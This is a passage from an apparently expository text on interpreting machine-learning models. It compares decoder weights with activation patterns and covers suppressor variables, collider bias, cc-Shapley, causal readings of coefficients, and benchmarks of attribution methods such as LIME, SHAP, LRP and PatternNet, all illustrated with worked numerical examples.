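Weichwald and colleagues suggest converting a linear decoder into an encoding model to apply the combined rules, provided that the variables are jointly Gaussian. This is risky if the decoder is imperfect because, as Haufe and colleagues concede, a pattern is only as good as the extracted factor. In the Gaussian example with a ridge penalty, we would conclude from the small pattern entry of x₂ that x₂ is an effect of the condition.

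### Collider bias and cc-Shapley

Holding a collider (a common effect of two variables) fixed creates an association between its causes, known as collider bias. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, explains that once we have seen the common effect, any evidence against one cause makes the other more probable. A suppressor's negative weight is often an example of this bias.

Martin and Haufe illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

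G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Glucose is a collider, C → G ← Y.

A patient with a glucose reading of 140 after an average breakfast (C = 60) has about a 93% probability of diabetes. For a patient with the same reading who ate much more (C = 100), the probability is about 2%, because the breakfast accounts for most of the high reading. The best classifier is linear, with a weight of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrate. The pattern entry for carbohydrate is zero.

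Someone who took the weight of −0.16 as a causal effect would recommend large breakfasts to prevent diabetes. Following this advice wouldn't change the classifier's output on average, because each extra unit of carbohydrate lowers the output by 0.16 directly but also raises glucose by 0.4, which raises the output by 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about a similar example in their 2024 paper. They also warn that even changing an input that is associated with a disease may not help the patient, since treating a symptom need not affect the underlying condition.

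Collider bias also affects Shapley values, a popular method of feature attribution. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when we learn the feature's value, taken over all the sets of other features that we might already know. With two features there are two cases, so the value for carbohydrate is

φ(C) = ½(P(Y | C) − P(Y)) + ½(P(Y | C, G) − P(Y | G))

where each P is the probability of diabetes given what follows the bar. The first bracket is zero. For the patient with a reading of 140 and the large breakfast, the second is 0.02 − 0.61, so carbohydrate gets a value of about −0.30. The large breakfast appears to protect the patient from diabetes.

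Martin and Haufe propose a variant, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), which uses the probabilities that would result from setting the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Setting glucose to 140 cuts the arrows that lead into it, so glucose no longer contains information about breakfast or diabetes. The second bracket becomes zero, and so does the cc-Shapley value of carbohydrate. The value of glucose remains about 0.17 because carbohydrate has no causes in the graph, so setting it has the same consequences as observing it. Knowing about breakfast still helps us interpret the glucose reading, but that help now counts towards the importance of glucose.

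Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a cc-Shapley value of zero if every path between it and the target is blocked when we hold nothing fixed. Covariance patterns for least squares have this property too, but Martin and Haufe want a measure that also captures features that matter only in combination, like the two factors of a product.

A cc-Shapley value is not a causal effect. The method deliberately intervenes on the other features but only observes the one it is scoring, so glucose gets a positive value here even though injecting a patient with glucose would not give them diabetes in this model. An earlier method, do-Shapley, intervenes on all the features and gives both features in this example a value of zero, which is correct for finding what causes diabetes but useless for finding what indicates it. Because cc-Shapley treats the features differently, its values, unlike ordinary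 Shapley values, do not add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average.

Martin and Haufe also tested the method on data on the concentrations of eight proteins, whose causal graph is known from earlier research. They predicted the amount of one protein, PKA, from the others. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive relation with PKA when considered alone, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative. Its cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relation. Collider bias is a plausible explanation because several colliders lie between the two proteins, but there is no independent measure of the correct importance to compare these values with.

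The method needs the causal graph and assumes no hidden causes are missing from it. It also needs two fitted models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features. With 8 features, each feature has 128 such sets, and this number doubles with every feature added.

### When the coefficient is the right quantity

In the examples so far, the target was often a cause of the inputs. If the inputs are causes of the target, the weights can be right and the pattern misleading. Suppose that the yield of a wheat field depends on fertiliser (x₁) and weeds (x₂):

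y = 2x₁ − x₂ + noise

Both inputs have variance 1 and the noise is independent of them. Fields with more fertiliser also have more weeds, with a correlation of 0.6. The covariances with the yield are

Cov(x₁, y) = 2 − 0.6 = 1.4
Cov(x₂, y) = −1 + 0.6 · 2 = 0.2

The least-squares weights are (2, −1), as in the equation, and the pattern is proportional to (1.4, 0.2). Weedy fields have slightly higher yields because they tend to have more fertiliser. A farmer who read the pattern as a list of effects would leave the weeds alone, but removing one unit of weeds without changing the fertiliser would raise the yield by 1.

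Pearl derives the general result. If the direct effects are α and β and the correlation between the causes is γ, then the covariance of x₁ with y is α + βγ, which mixes in the effect of the other cause. The least-squares weight removes the mixture:

w₁ = [(α + βγ) − γ(β + αγ)] / (1 − γ²) = α

A weight of this kind measures an input's direct effect, which excludes any effect through the other inputs. Suppose the correlation arises because fertiliser feeds the weeds. One more unit of fertiliser then adds 2 to the yield directly, but it also produces 0.6 units of weeds, which lower the yield by 0.6. The total effect is 1.4, which equals the covariance. A farmer deciding how much fertiliser to buy needs this total rather than the weight. For the weeds, the causal effect is still the weight of −1, not the covariance of 0.2.

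*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing a Linear Causal Interpretation* (Shimokawa, 2025) gives a condition under which we can interpret all the weights of a linear model causally. For every input, the other inputs must block each path to the target that begins with an arrow pointing into that input. Each weight then measures its input's effect on the target, excluding any effect that runs through the other inputs. A model that decodes a stimulus from brain activity fails this condition. The stimulus causes the activity, so an arrow runs directly from the target into an input, and no other input can block that path.

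A missing cause can also violate the condition. Suppose that farmers spread more fertiliser on weedy fields and on fields with good soil, and that nobody measured the soil. Soil quality has variance 1 and is unrelated to weeds, and each unit of it adds 0.4 to the fertiliser and 0.8 to the yield. The weights on fertiliser and weeds then change from (2, −1) to (2.5, −1.3). The fertiliser weight now includes part of the soil's effect. The weight on weeds is also wrong, because fertiliser is a collider between weeds and soil. Among fields with equal fertiliser, the weedy ones tend to have poorer soil.

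Adding an input to a model can make a causal estimate worse. *Causal inference*, a course text, reproduces datasets by McGowan and colleagues in which the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of an exposure. Adding a second input changes the exposure's coefficient to 0.50 if that input is a confounder, 0.55 if it is a collider and 0 if it is a mediator. The true total effects are 0.5, 1 and 1, so adding the input corrects the estimate only for the confounder. In the mediator data, the coefficient of 0 is a correct estimate of the direct effect.

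Most decoders in neuroscience predict stimuli, but some predict behaviour. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder of behaviour runs in the same direction as the brain's processing, so it can serve as a model of how activity produces behaviour. Much can still go wrong in interpreting such a decoder, as Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup show with an example in which activity in four brain regions precedes performance in a motor task.

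| Region | True total effect on performance | Slope of the region on performance | Decoder weight, all regions | Decoder weight without M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| M | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | (left out) |
| D | 0 | −2.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The slopes come from regressing each region on performance, so they are proportional to the pattern of a least-squares decoder. D has the largest slope even though it has no effect on performance, and the slope for T has the wrong sign.

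Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup also count the full decoder as misleading, because it gives T and C zero weight although both influence performance. But they are comparing its weights with total effects. The weights are correct as direct effects, because T and C act only through M. The weights of the decoder without M cannot be defended this way, since the weight on C has the wrong sign and the largest weight is on D. A researcher who had never recorded from M could not tell this from the weights.

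### Correlated processes

The wheat example has a counterpart in brain data, where the pattern for one process is also nonzero at channels that record correlated processes. Suppose one channel records a signal s and another records a different process q, both with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The filter for s is (1, 0) and its pattern is (1, 0.5). Here, a surgeon could locate s better from the filter than from the pattern.

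As with the heartbeat that speeds up during a task, Haufe and colleagues don't count this as an error. They add that maps of covariances, encoding weights or small-region decoding accuracies can't separate correlated processes either. But these points only justify using the pattern as a map of associations. The surgeon needs to know what a cut will do, so a region that merely accompanies the function is a false positive for that purpose.

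Experiments can break such correlations. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend controlling neural activity where possible, to test whether it affects behaviour as a model suggests. Haufe and colleagues discuss optogenetics, which switches genetically modified neurons on and off with light. When experimenters set the brain activity and measure the behaviour, the activity serves as the known quantity s and the behaviour as the data. A model that computes behaviour from activity is then a forward model, and we can interpret its weights.

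If the experimenters also set each region independently of the others, the inputs are uncorrelated and the choice between weights and covariances matters much less. If they set fertiliser and weeds independently and at random in a field trial, each with variance 1, their covariances with the yield would be 2 and −1, the same as the weights.

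## Whether feature attributions should flag inputs without signal

A large neural network has too many weights to read one by one, and no single weight describes what an input does. People instead explain such models with feature attribution methods, which give each input a score for its part in the model's output. Most of these methods also work on linear models, which are a good place to check them because we know what every weight does. Many of the methods return the weight itself, or the weight multiplied by the input, when applied to a linear model. A suppressor then gets a score for the same reason that it gets a weight. Whether this is a mistake depends on what people use the score for.

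### How LIME and SHAP lead back to the weights

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. For the linear model wᵀx + b, the gradient for input j is w_j.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It generates many random variations of an example, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to these outputs, with variations closer to the example counting more. The coefficients of the fitted model are the scores. If the original model is linear, its own weights reproduce every output exactly, so the fit returns approximately those weights, as Wilming and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods*. LIME typically varies the inputs independently of each other, so the fit doesn't account for the correlation that gave the suppressor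 its weight.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) approximates Shapley values, which we met in the diabetes example. The common version represents an unknown input by values drawn from the whole dataset, whatever the known inputs are. In a linear model, an unknown input then contributes its weight times its mean, and a known input contributes its weight times its actual value. Learning x_j always changes the prediction by the same amount, whichever other inputs we know, so its Shapley value is

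φ_j = w_j · (x_j − mean of x_j)

The imagined disease adds 20 mmHg to blood pressure and is unrelated to age. Suppose the average patient is 50, normal pressure at that age is 120, and half of the patients have the disease. The model computes pressure − 0.5 · age, which is 95 for every healthy patient and 115 for every patient with the disease. The average output is 105, so the scores for a patient with the disease must add up to 10.

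| Patient with the disease | Pressure | Score for pressure | Score for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years old | 130 | 0 | +10 |
| 70 years old | 150 | +20 | −10 |

For the younger patient, SHAP attributes the whole diagnosis to age. A doctor would probably conclude that young people are at higher risk, but the disease is equally common at every age. The model subtracts less for a young patient because a blood pressure of 130 is high for a 30-year-old.

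### A benchmark with known signal locations

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark to find out how often attribution methods flag such inputs, described in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated images of 8 × 8 pixels with the layout of the 2014 simulation by Haufe and colleagues, in which the signal is in the two left corners and the distractor is in the two upper corners. They count a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the class, so any score in the right half of the image is a false positive.

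They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, from no signal to a signal that made up 8% of the data. They trained logistic regression on 800 images from each dataset and used the rest for validation. At the highest signal strength the classifiers were almost perfect, so a poor model could not explain any errors in the maps. They scored each map by the probability that a pixel with signal ranks above a pixel without it, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect map.

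LIME and two methods that shuffle one input at a time levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs, did moderately well. Activation patterns and three closely related methods did best, approaching 1 at the highest signal strength. The shuffling methods and LRP gave the upper right corner, which had no signal, much more importance than the lower left corner, which had the signal without the distractor. When Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left corner, so that the classifier had to rely more on the suppressors, the false positives got worse.

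This ranking favours activation patterns by design. The data follow the linear forward model behind activation patterns, and the benchmark scores maps by how well they show where the signal is, which is what a pattern estimates. The weights would have ranked first if the benchmark had scored maps by how well they show which pixels affect the output. The result is still a useful warning against reading a LIME or SHAP map as a map of the signal.

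### Which methods give a suppressor zero

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods*, Wilming and colleagues analyzed a two-input Gaussian problem in which only x₁ depends on the class and the noise in the two inputs is correlated. They used algebra instead of simulation to derive the score that each method gives x₂ when the classifier is the best possible one. In the table of results, w₂ is the weight on x₂ and σ₂ is the standard deviation of x₂. Both inputs have a mean of zero.

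| Method | What it measures | Score for the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Change in output per unit of x₂ | w₂ |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient accumulated along a path from a baseline x₂′ | w₂(x₂ − x₂′) |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations | Average change on learning x₂ | w₂x₂ |
| SHAP, using correlations | The same, with unknown inputs estimated from known ones | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output after setting x₂ to a value | w₂x₂ |
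| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error after removing x₂ | w₂²σ₂² |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling x₂ | 2w₂²σ₂² |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that reverses the decision | Changes x₂ as well as x₁ |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of x₂ with the output | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among examples with the same x₂ | 0 |
| FIRM | Spread of that average as x₂ varies | 0 |
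| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Patterns passed back through a network | 0 |
| Shapley values of R², one fitted model | Share of the explained variance | 0 |

The factor of 2 can be seen in the heartbeat example, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Removing x₂ leaves the heartbeat in the output, which raises the average squared error from 0 to 9, the variance of d. Shuffling x₂ also leaves it there but adds a second, unrelated heartbeat, which raises the error to 18.

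The methods that give x₂ a score of zero all depend on how x₂, taken alone, relates to the output or the target. Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the methods' use of the correlations in the data, but this can't be the whole explanation, because one version of SHAP also uses the correlations and still gives x₂ a nonzero score. As with the breakfast in the diabetes example, learning x₂ after x₁ changes the prediction, which is the collider bias that cc-Shapley removes.

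The score in the last row of the table is zero only if the analyst takes a shortcut, which is to fit one model and divide up its R² (the share of variance that the model explains). The original method requires fitting a new model for every set of inputs. Adding the suppressor then raises R², and the suppressor gets half of the gain. In the Gaussian example with weights (1, 2), R² rises from 0.69 to 0.84, so x₂ would get a score of about 0.08.

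Researchers also use pixel flipping to test other methods. They remove the inputs that a method scored highly and call the method faithful if the model becomes much worse. Removing a suppressor makes the model worse, as in the heartbeat example, so these tests reward a method for flagging suppressors, while the benchmark penalises it.

Later work extended these tests to harder problems. In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a platform meant to combine the linear benchmark with two others. In one, a classifier must distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped figures against various backgrounds, including in problems that no linear model can solve. In the other, it must tell whether artificial lesions added to brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults are round or irregular. They report that popular methods often struggled to beat random baselines. By 2026, Clark and colleagues had also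 tested whitening, which removes correlations from the inputs, and the same line of research had produced new methods, such as PatternLocal, that are meant to ignore suppressors.

### Do explanations mostly highlight what stands out?

Suppressors may not be the main problem with attribution maps of photographs. In a well-known 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier of horses and cars and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut. Many people took the map as proof that attribution can reveal what a model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the map would have looked different if the watermark had not been a shortcut.

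They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so the watermark contained no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on each version.

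The networks trained on the confounded images learned the shortcut. The table shows the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Next, Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever images the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether training had made the watermark informative explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter,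 which uses no information from any network, also picked out the watermark.

They then inverted the colour encoding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, and repeated the experiment. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. For two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to the area it covered. For two others it still raised the importance, and the fifth, integrated gradients, gave mixed results.

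Multiplying each weight by its input probably explains part of this. Suppose a linear model gives a pixel a weight of 2 and the pixel's brightness is 0.9, so its score is 1.8. If the image is inverted, the pixel's value becomes 0.1 and the equivalent model gives it a weight of −2, so its score is −0.2. Apart from the signs of the weights, only the constant b has to change to keep every output the same. A method whose scores grow with the input's value will favour bright areas under one encoding and dark areas under the other.

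A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the lightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened images than in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's salience, meaning how much it stands out in the image, drives its importance more than its information about the task does. The evidence is strong for the networks and methods they tested, but they used only one type of network and left the methods at their default settings. They also didn't control the information in the animals themselves, and the animals might have received even higher scores. A high score can correctly reflect a watermark's influence even when the training images had no watermarks. Networks trained without watermarks ranked images less well when half of the images had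 one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark did affect their outputs.

The results don't support suppression as the main cause of the high scores either. If suppression were the main cause, the watermark's importance should have been higher in networks trained on the balanced images than in networks that had never seen a watermark, but it was lower.

### Association with the target or influence on the output

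In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Haufe and colleagues argue that the field lacks a definition of a correct explanation. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives nonzero scores only to inputs that are statistically associated with the target. A suppressor must therefore get a score of zero. The property doesn't constrain the size of the other scores, and Haufe and colleagues don't claim that it is sufficient for a good explanation.

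The opposing view is that an attribution describes the model, and a model that gives age a weight does use age. Many researchers build this view into axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine three common ones:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the example and the output for a fixed baseline.
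- Sensitivity: an input that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores.

Sensitivity, completeness and linearity together determine the scores for any linear model. We can write the model as a sum of small models, each of which multiplies one input by its weight. In the small model for input j, the other inputs don't affect the output, so by sensitivity they get zero. By completeness, input j must then get the whole difference between the output and the baseline output, w_j(x_j − x_j′), where x_j′ is the input's baseline value. By linearity, each input's score in the full model is the sum of its scores in the small models, so input j's score is still w_j(x_j − x_j′).

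So no method can satisfy all three axioms and also give every suppressor a score of zero. The axioms refer only to the function the model computes, but whether an input is a suppressor depends on the data. The function with weights w = (1, 1) uses two signals in one dataset and cancels a distractor in another, and the axioms require the same scores for both.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves find the axioms too restrictive. They keep linearity, add continuity, and show that every remaining method is a weighted sum of the model's outputs over all possible input vectors, so methods differ only in how they weight those outputs. One weighting gives the coefficient w_j, which they call a natural attribution for a linear model. Another gives the M-plot, the average output among examples that share the same value of x_j, which is flat for the suppressor in the Gaussian problem. Their framework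 therefore allows both methods that flag a suppressor and methods that don't. But when they measure the quality of an attribution for a linear model, they count the inputs with large coefficients as the ones it should find, so a method that left out a suppressor with a large coefficient would score lower.

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) also favour attributions that follow a linear model's weights. Their method varies the inputs slightly around an example and measures how much the output's variance falls when one input is fixed. For a linear model with inputs varied independently, the size of input j's score is w_j² times the variance of the changes made to that input. In the earlier example, varying pressure and age in proportion to their variances gives age 26% of the total. Gajewski and colleagues criticise SHAP because its scores depend on the whole dataset and can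 change even when the model near the example does not. Haufe and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism, that most methods take too little account of how the data are distributed.

Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use an input. Suppose x₁ = s − d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is the distractor. The output x₁ + x₂ equals s and is statistically independent of x₂. Changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the output, but changing d changes both inputs and leaves the output the same. Whether the model uses x₂ therefore depends on which change we mean.

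In the earlier example, where the response is the product of two inputs that are each 1 or −1, their requirement means both inputs must score zero, although together they determine the response completely. Martin and Haufe make this objection to scoring inputs one at a time, though their own example uses the values 0 and 1, for which each input is associated with the product. The requirement also allows any score for an input whose correlation with the target is only 0.01, and Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target.

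### Debugging, discovery and advice

Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different explanations, and that a developer may want to know every input a model uses in order to remove the rest. An explanation for this purpose has to include suppressors. If the second sensor in the heartbeat example fails, the model's output is wrong, and a developer could not tell from the pattern (1, 0) that this could happen. The model can also fail when the relation between the inputs changes. Suppose a new treatment keeps normal pressure at 120 regardless of age. An 80-year-old with the disease then has a pressure of 140, and the model computes 140 − 40 = 100, which is below the midpoint of 105, so it misses the disease. A developer who believed that age was unimportant would not know to check how the model uses it.

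Developers also debug models by looking for shortcuts, but a list of influential inputs can mislead them. Clark and colleagues describe a watermark that covers part of the animal and part of the background. It is equally common in both classes, so it carries no information about the class by itself, but it makes the pixels on the animal harder to interpret. A good model could use the watermarked background to estimate the watermark's effect and subtract it from the animal. An attribution method that highlighted the watermark would correctly show that the model uses it, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the model was relying on a shortcut, and "correcting" it could make it less accurate.

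A similar mistake is possible with protected attributes. A hiring model may give sex a weight because sex predicts performance, or because the weight removes the effect of sex from another input. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. For the watermark, a simple test is to run the model on images where the watermark is equally common in both classes. Networks that had learned the shortcut dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 on these images, while networks trained on balanced images stayed at 0.89.

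The case for requiring association is stronger in scientific discovery. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease would waste time and money on a gene that only corrects the measurement of another. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only inputs that both influence the model and are associated with the target. This would remove pure suppressors, but it could also remove the discoveries people most hope to get from complex models. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on an interaction of several unknown genetic factors. If those factors combined like the two inputs in the product, Haufe and colleagues' own requirement would exclude all of them.

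Neither view is enough for advice on what to change. Consider the 70-year-old with the disease and a pressure of 150. If we measure distance in mmHg and years, the smallest change that brings the model's output down to the midpoint is to lower the pressure by 8 and raise the age by 4. This is absurd as medical advice. Four years of ageing would also raise the patient's pressure by 2, so waiting would not change the output. A method that satisfied the association requirement would drop age and recommend lowering the pressure, but in this example high pressure is a symptom of the disease, so lowering it would not cure the patient.

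The advice makes more sense when the person wants to change the model's output. A bank may refuse a loan because a model predicts that the applicant won't repay it. The applicant needs to know which inputs affect the output, including any suppressors, and which of them can change without changing the others. Whether following the advice would also make the applicant more likely to repay is a separate, causal question.

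## Extending activation patterns to nonlinear models

A linear model's weights are the same for all input values, so one pattern describes it completely. In a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, the effect of one input on the output depends on the values of the others. Haufe and colleagues noted in 2013 that nonlinear models are just as hard to interpret as linear ones, but their theorem covers only linear models.

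A small example from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, shows the difficulty. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent Gaussian quantities with mean 0, and give each a variance of 1. The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, and the inputs are

x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d

The third input is a suppressor, which a model needs to remove d from the other two. The best classifier uses the sign of

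f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

Near any point, f behaves like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of f, (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). When s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the weights are (−1, 1, 2), and the suppressor has the largest weight. When s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 1, all three signs are reversed. When both signals are 1, the weights are (1, 1, 0). No single weight vector or activation pattern could therefore describe this model.

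### One score per input for the whole model

We can still apply the other form of the rule, a = Cov[x, f(x)] / Var[f(x)], to any model, because it depends only on the inputs and outputs, not the weights. This amounts to linearly regressing each input on the output, so it captures only linear relations. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian input and the output is x², x determines the output completely, but their covariance is zero.

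Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, had already proposed a score that handles this case. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) has two steps. For each value t that an input can take, we average the model's output over all examples in which the input has that value:

q_j(t) = average of f(x) given x_j = t

The importance score of input x_j is the standard deviation of q_j as x_j varies over the data. If q_j is flat, the average output is the same for every value of x_j, and the score is zero. For the output x², the curve is q(t) = t² and the score is √2.

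For a linear model with Gaussian inputs, the curve is a straight line with slope Cov[x_j, ŝ] / Var[x_j], so the score is

Q_j = Cov[x_j, ŝ] / Std(x_j)

if we keep the sign. This is the pattern entry multiplied by the variance of the output and divided by the standard deviation of the input. If we also scale the output to variance 1, as Zien and colleagues recommend for comparing models, we get the input's structure coefficient.

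FIRM can also score features that the model never uses directly. In one simulation, Zien and colleagues planted the DNA motif GATTACA in 2,500 random sequences, replacing one letter of each copy with a random letter, so only about a quarter of the copies were intact. They then trained a support vector machine to distinguish these sequences from 2,500 without a planted motif. The weight on the full motif was erratic, because shorter pieces of it were more reliable indicators. FIRM correctly ranked the full motif highest, since any sequence that contains it also contains all the pieces with large weights.

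In the example with three inputs, however, FIRM gives every input a score of zero. Knowing x₁ tells us something about s₁ but nothing about s₂, so the average of s₁s₂ remains zero. An analyst could score the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) instead, but would first have to guess that it matters.

Estimating q_j also takes many examples near every value of x_j. Zien and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One fits a straight line to q_j, which brings back the problem with x². The other assumes Gaussian inputs and applies the linear conversion to the gradient at the average input. In the three-input example that gradient is (0, 0, 0), so this shortcut doesn't detect any of the inputs either.

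### The signal in a single neuron

We could convert a network one neuron at a time. A neuron in a typical image network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, u = wᵀx, and passes it through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Before the ReLU is applied, the neuron is a linear model. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) used this fact to extend activation patterns to deep networks.

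They split a neuron's input into a signal, which produces u, and a distractor, which the weights cancel. A signal estimator S(x) is a guess at the signal part. Requiring the estimated signal to produce the right output is not enough, because infinitely many guesses do. They therefore measure the quality of an estimator by what it leaves behind:

quality = 1 − max over v of Corr(u, vᵀ(x − S(x)))

Here v is any set of weights applied to the leftover x − S(x). If some weighted sum of the leftover's components still predicts u well, the estimator has missed part of the signal.

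In the heartbeat example, where x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and w = (1, −1), suppose the signal points along the weights. The estimated signal is then (0.5s, −0.5s), and both leftovers equal 0.5s + d. Their correlation with s is 0.16, so the quality is 0.84. With the pattern (1, 0), the leftovers are (d, d) and the quality is 1. In general, the quality of a linear estimator is highest when the leftovers have no covariance with u, which gives a = Cov[x, u] / Var[u], the same pattern that Haufe and colleagues derived. The measure is rather insensitive, since the weights score 0.84 despite placing half of the signal in a channel that has none. It also doesn't penalize an estimator that returns the whole input as signal, because nothing is left over.

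The ReLU calls for one change. When u is negative the neuron outputs zero, so its weights don't need to cancel a distractor precisely on those examples. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate patterns for positive and negative u. The pattern for the active side is

a₊ ∝ E₊[xu] − E₊[x]·E[u]

where E₊ averages over the examples with positive u and E averages over all examples. They scale it so that wᵀa₊ = 1.

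### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Software computes the gradient of a network's output by working backward to the inputs. At each layer, it multiplies by the weights and drops the neurons that the ReLU switched off. PatternNet follows the same procedure but replaces each neuron's weights w with its pattern a₊, which produces an image that estimates the signal the network detected. PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the product of the weight and the matching pattern entry, which produces a heat map of how much each pixel's signal contributed to the output. For the single neuron in the heartbeat example, the gradient is (1, −1), and both methods give (1, 0).

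Kindermans and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 16 layers of weights, using photographs from ImageNet. They learned the patterns from half of the training images and measured their quality on 50,000 new ones. The weight direction captured some of the signal in the first layer, but in higher layers it did little better than a random direction. The linear pattern worked well in the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image. In the last three layers, where each neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer, the separate patterns for positive and negative u did best. These results were good evidence that weights and patterns also diverge inside real networks.

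They also replaced 9 × 9 patches of each image with their average colour, starting with those a heat map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer fell. PatternAttribution caused the fastest drop by a large margin. The version with the plain linear pattern beat only a random order. But this test is a form of pixel flipping, on which a method can also score well by finding suppressors.

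A more basic problem with PatternNet is that finding the correct pattern for every neuron doesn't guarantee a correct pattern for the whole network. Suppose a network's first layer copies the two heartbeat channels, giving neurons s + d and d, and its second layer subtracts the second neuron from the first. If we add constants that keep all the neurons active, the network is linear and its true pattern is (1, 0). The pattern of the neuron that copies x₁ is (10, 9) / 10 = (1, 0.9), because x₂ varies with x₁. The output neuron's pattern is (1, 0), so PatternNet follows only the neuron that copies x₁ and returns (1, 0.9), which wrongly attributes signal to the suppressor x₂.

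This happens because PatternNet treats correlated neurons one at a time. Converting the first layer jointly, using the theorem for several outputs, would give (1, 0). PatternAttribution also gives (1, 0) here because the weight from x₂ to that neuron is zero. However, no theorem guarantees this for deep networks in general.

### Maps that ignore the last layers

The most damaging criticism of these methods concerns a family that changes the rules of the backward pass. A network's last layers determine which class it chooses, so replacing their weights with random numbers makes its answers meaningless, and a map that explains those answers should change. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed.

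*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended this check to more methods on VGG-16 and another image network, ResNet-50. The maps from PatternAttribution, deep Taylor decomposition and the common versions of LRP barely depended on the later layers. When the last layer of VGG-16 was randomised, only the sign of the PatternAttribution map changed. The methods that failed also produced almost identical maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one. Among the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with a reference value, succeeded.

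Sixt and colleagues proved why this happens for several of these methods. These methods multiply by a matrix without negative entries at every layer, and a long product of such matrices turns all vectors towards the same direction. For example, suppose each of three layers multiplies by the matrix [2, 1; 1, 2]. The vector (1, 0) for "cat" becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). The vector (0, 1) for "dog" ends as (13, 14). The starting vectors were perpendicular, but the cosine similarity of the results is 0.997. After enough layers, the choice of class can affect only the length or sign of the map.

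The argument is different for the pattern methods, whose matrices can have negative entries. Computing a pattern means multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which pulls the patterns of all the neurons in a layer towards the direction in which their inputs vary most. In almost all layers of VGG-16, the patterns were more than six times as strong along one direction as along any perpendicular one. PatternNet's backward vectors were among the fastest to align. PatternAttribution's aligned more slowly, and Sixt and colleagues could not prove that they must align. The experimental results are clear, but the explanation for PatternAttribution draws on a single set of patterns.

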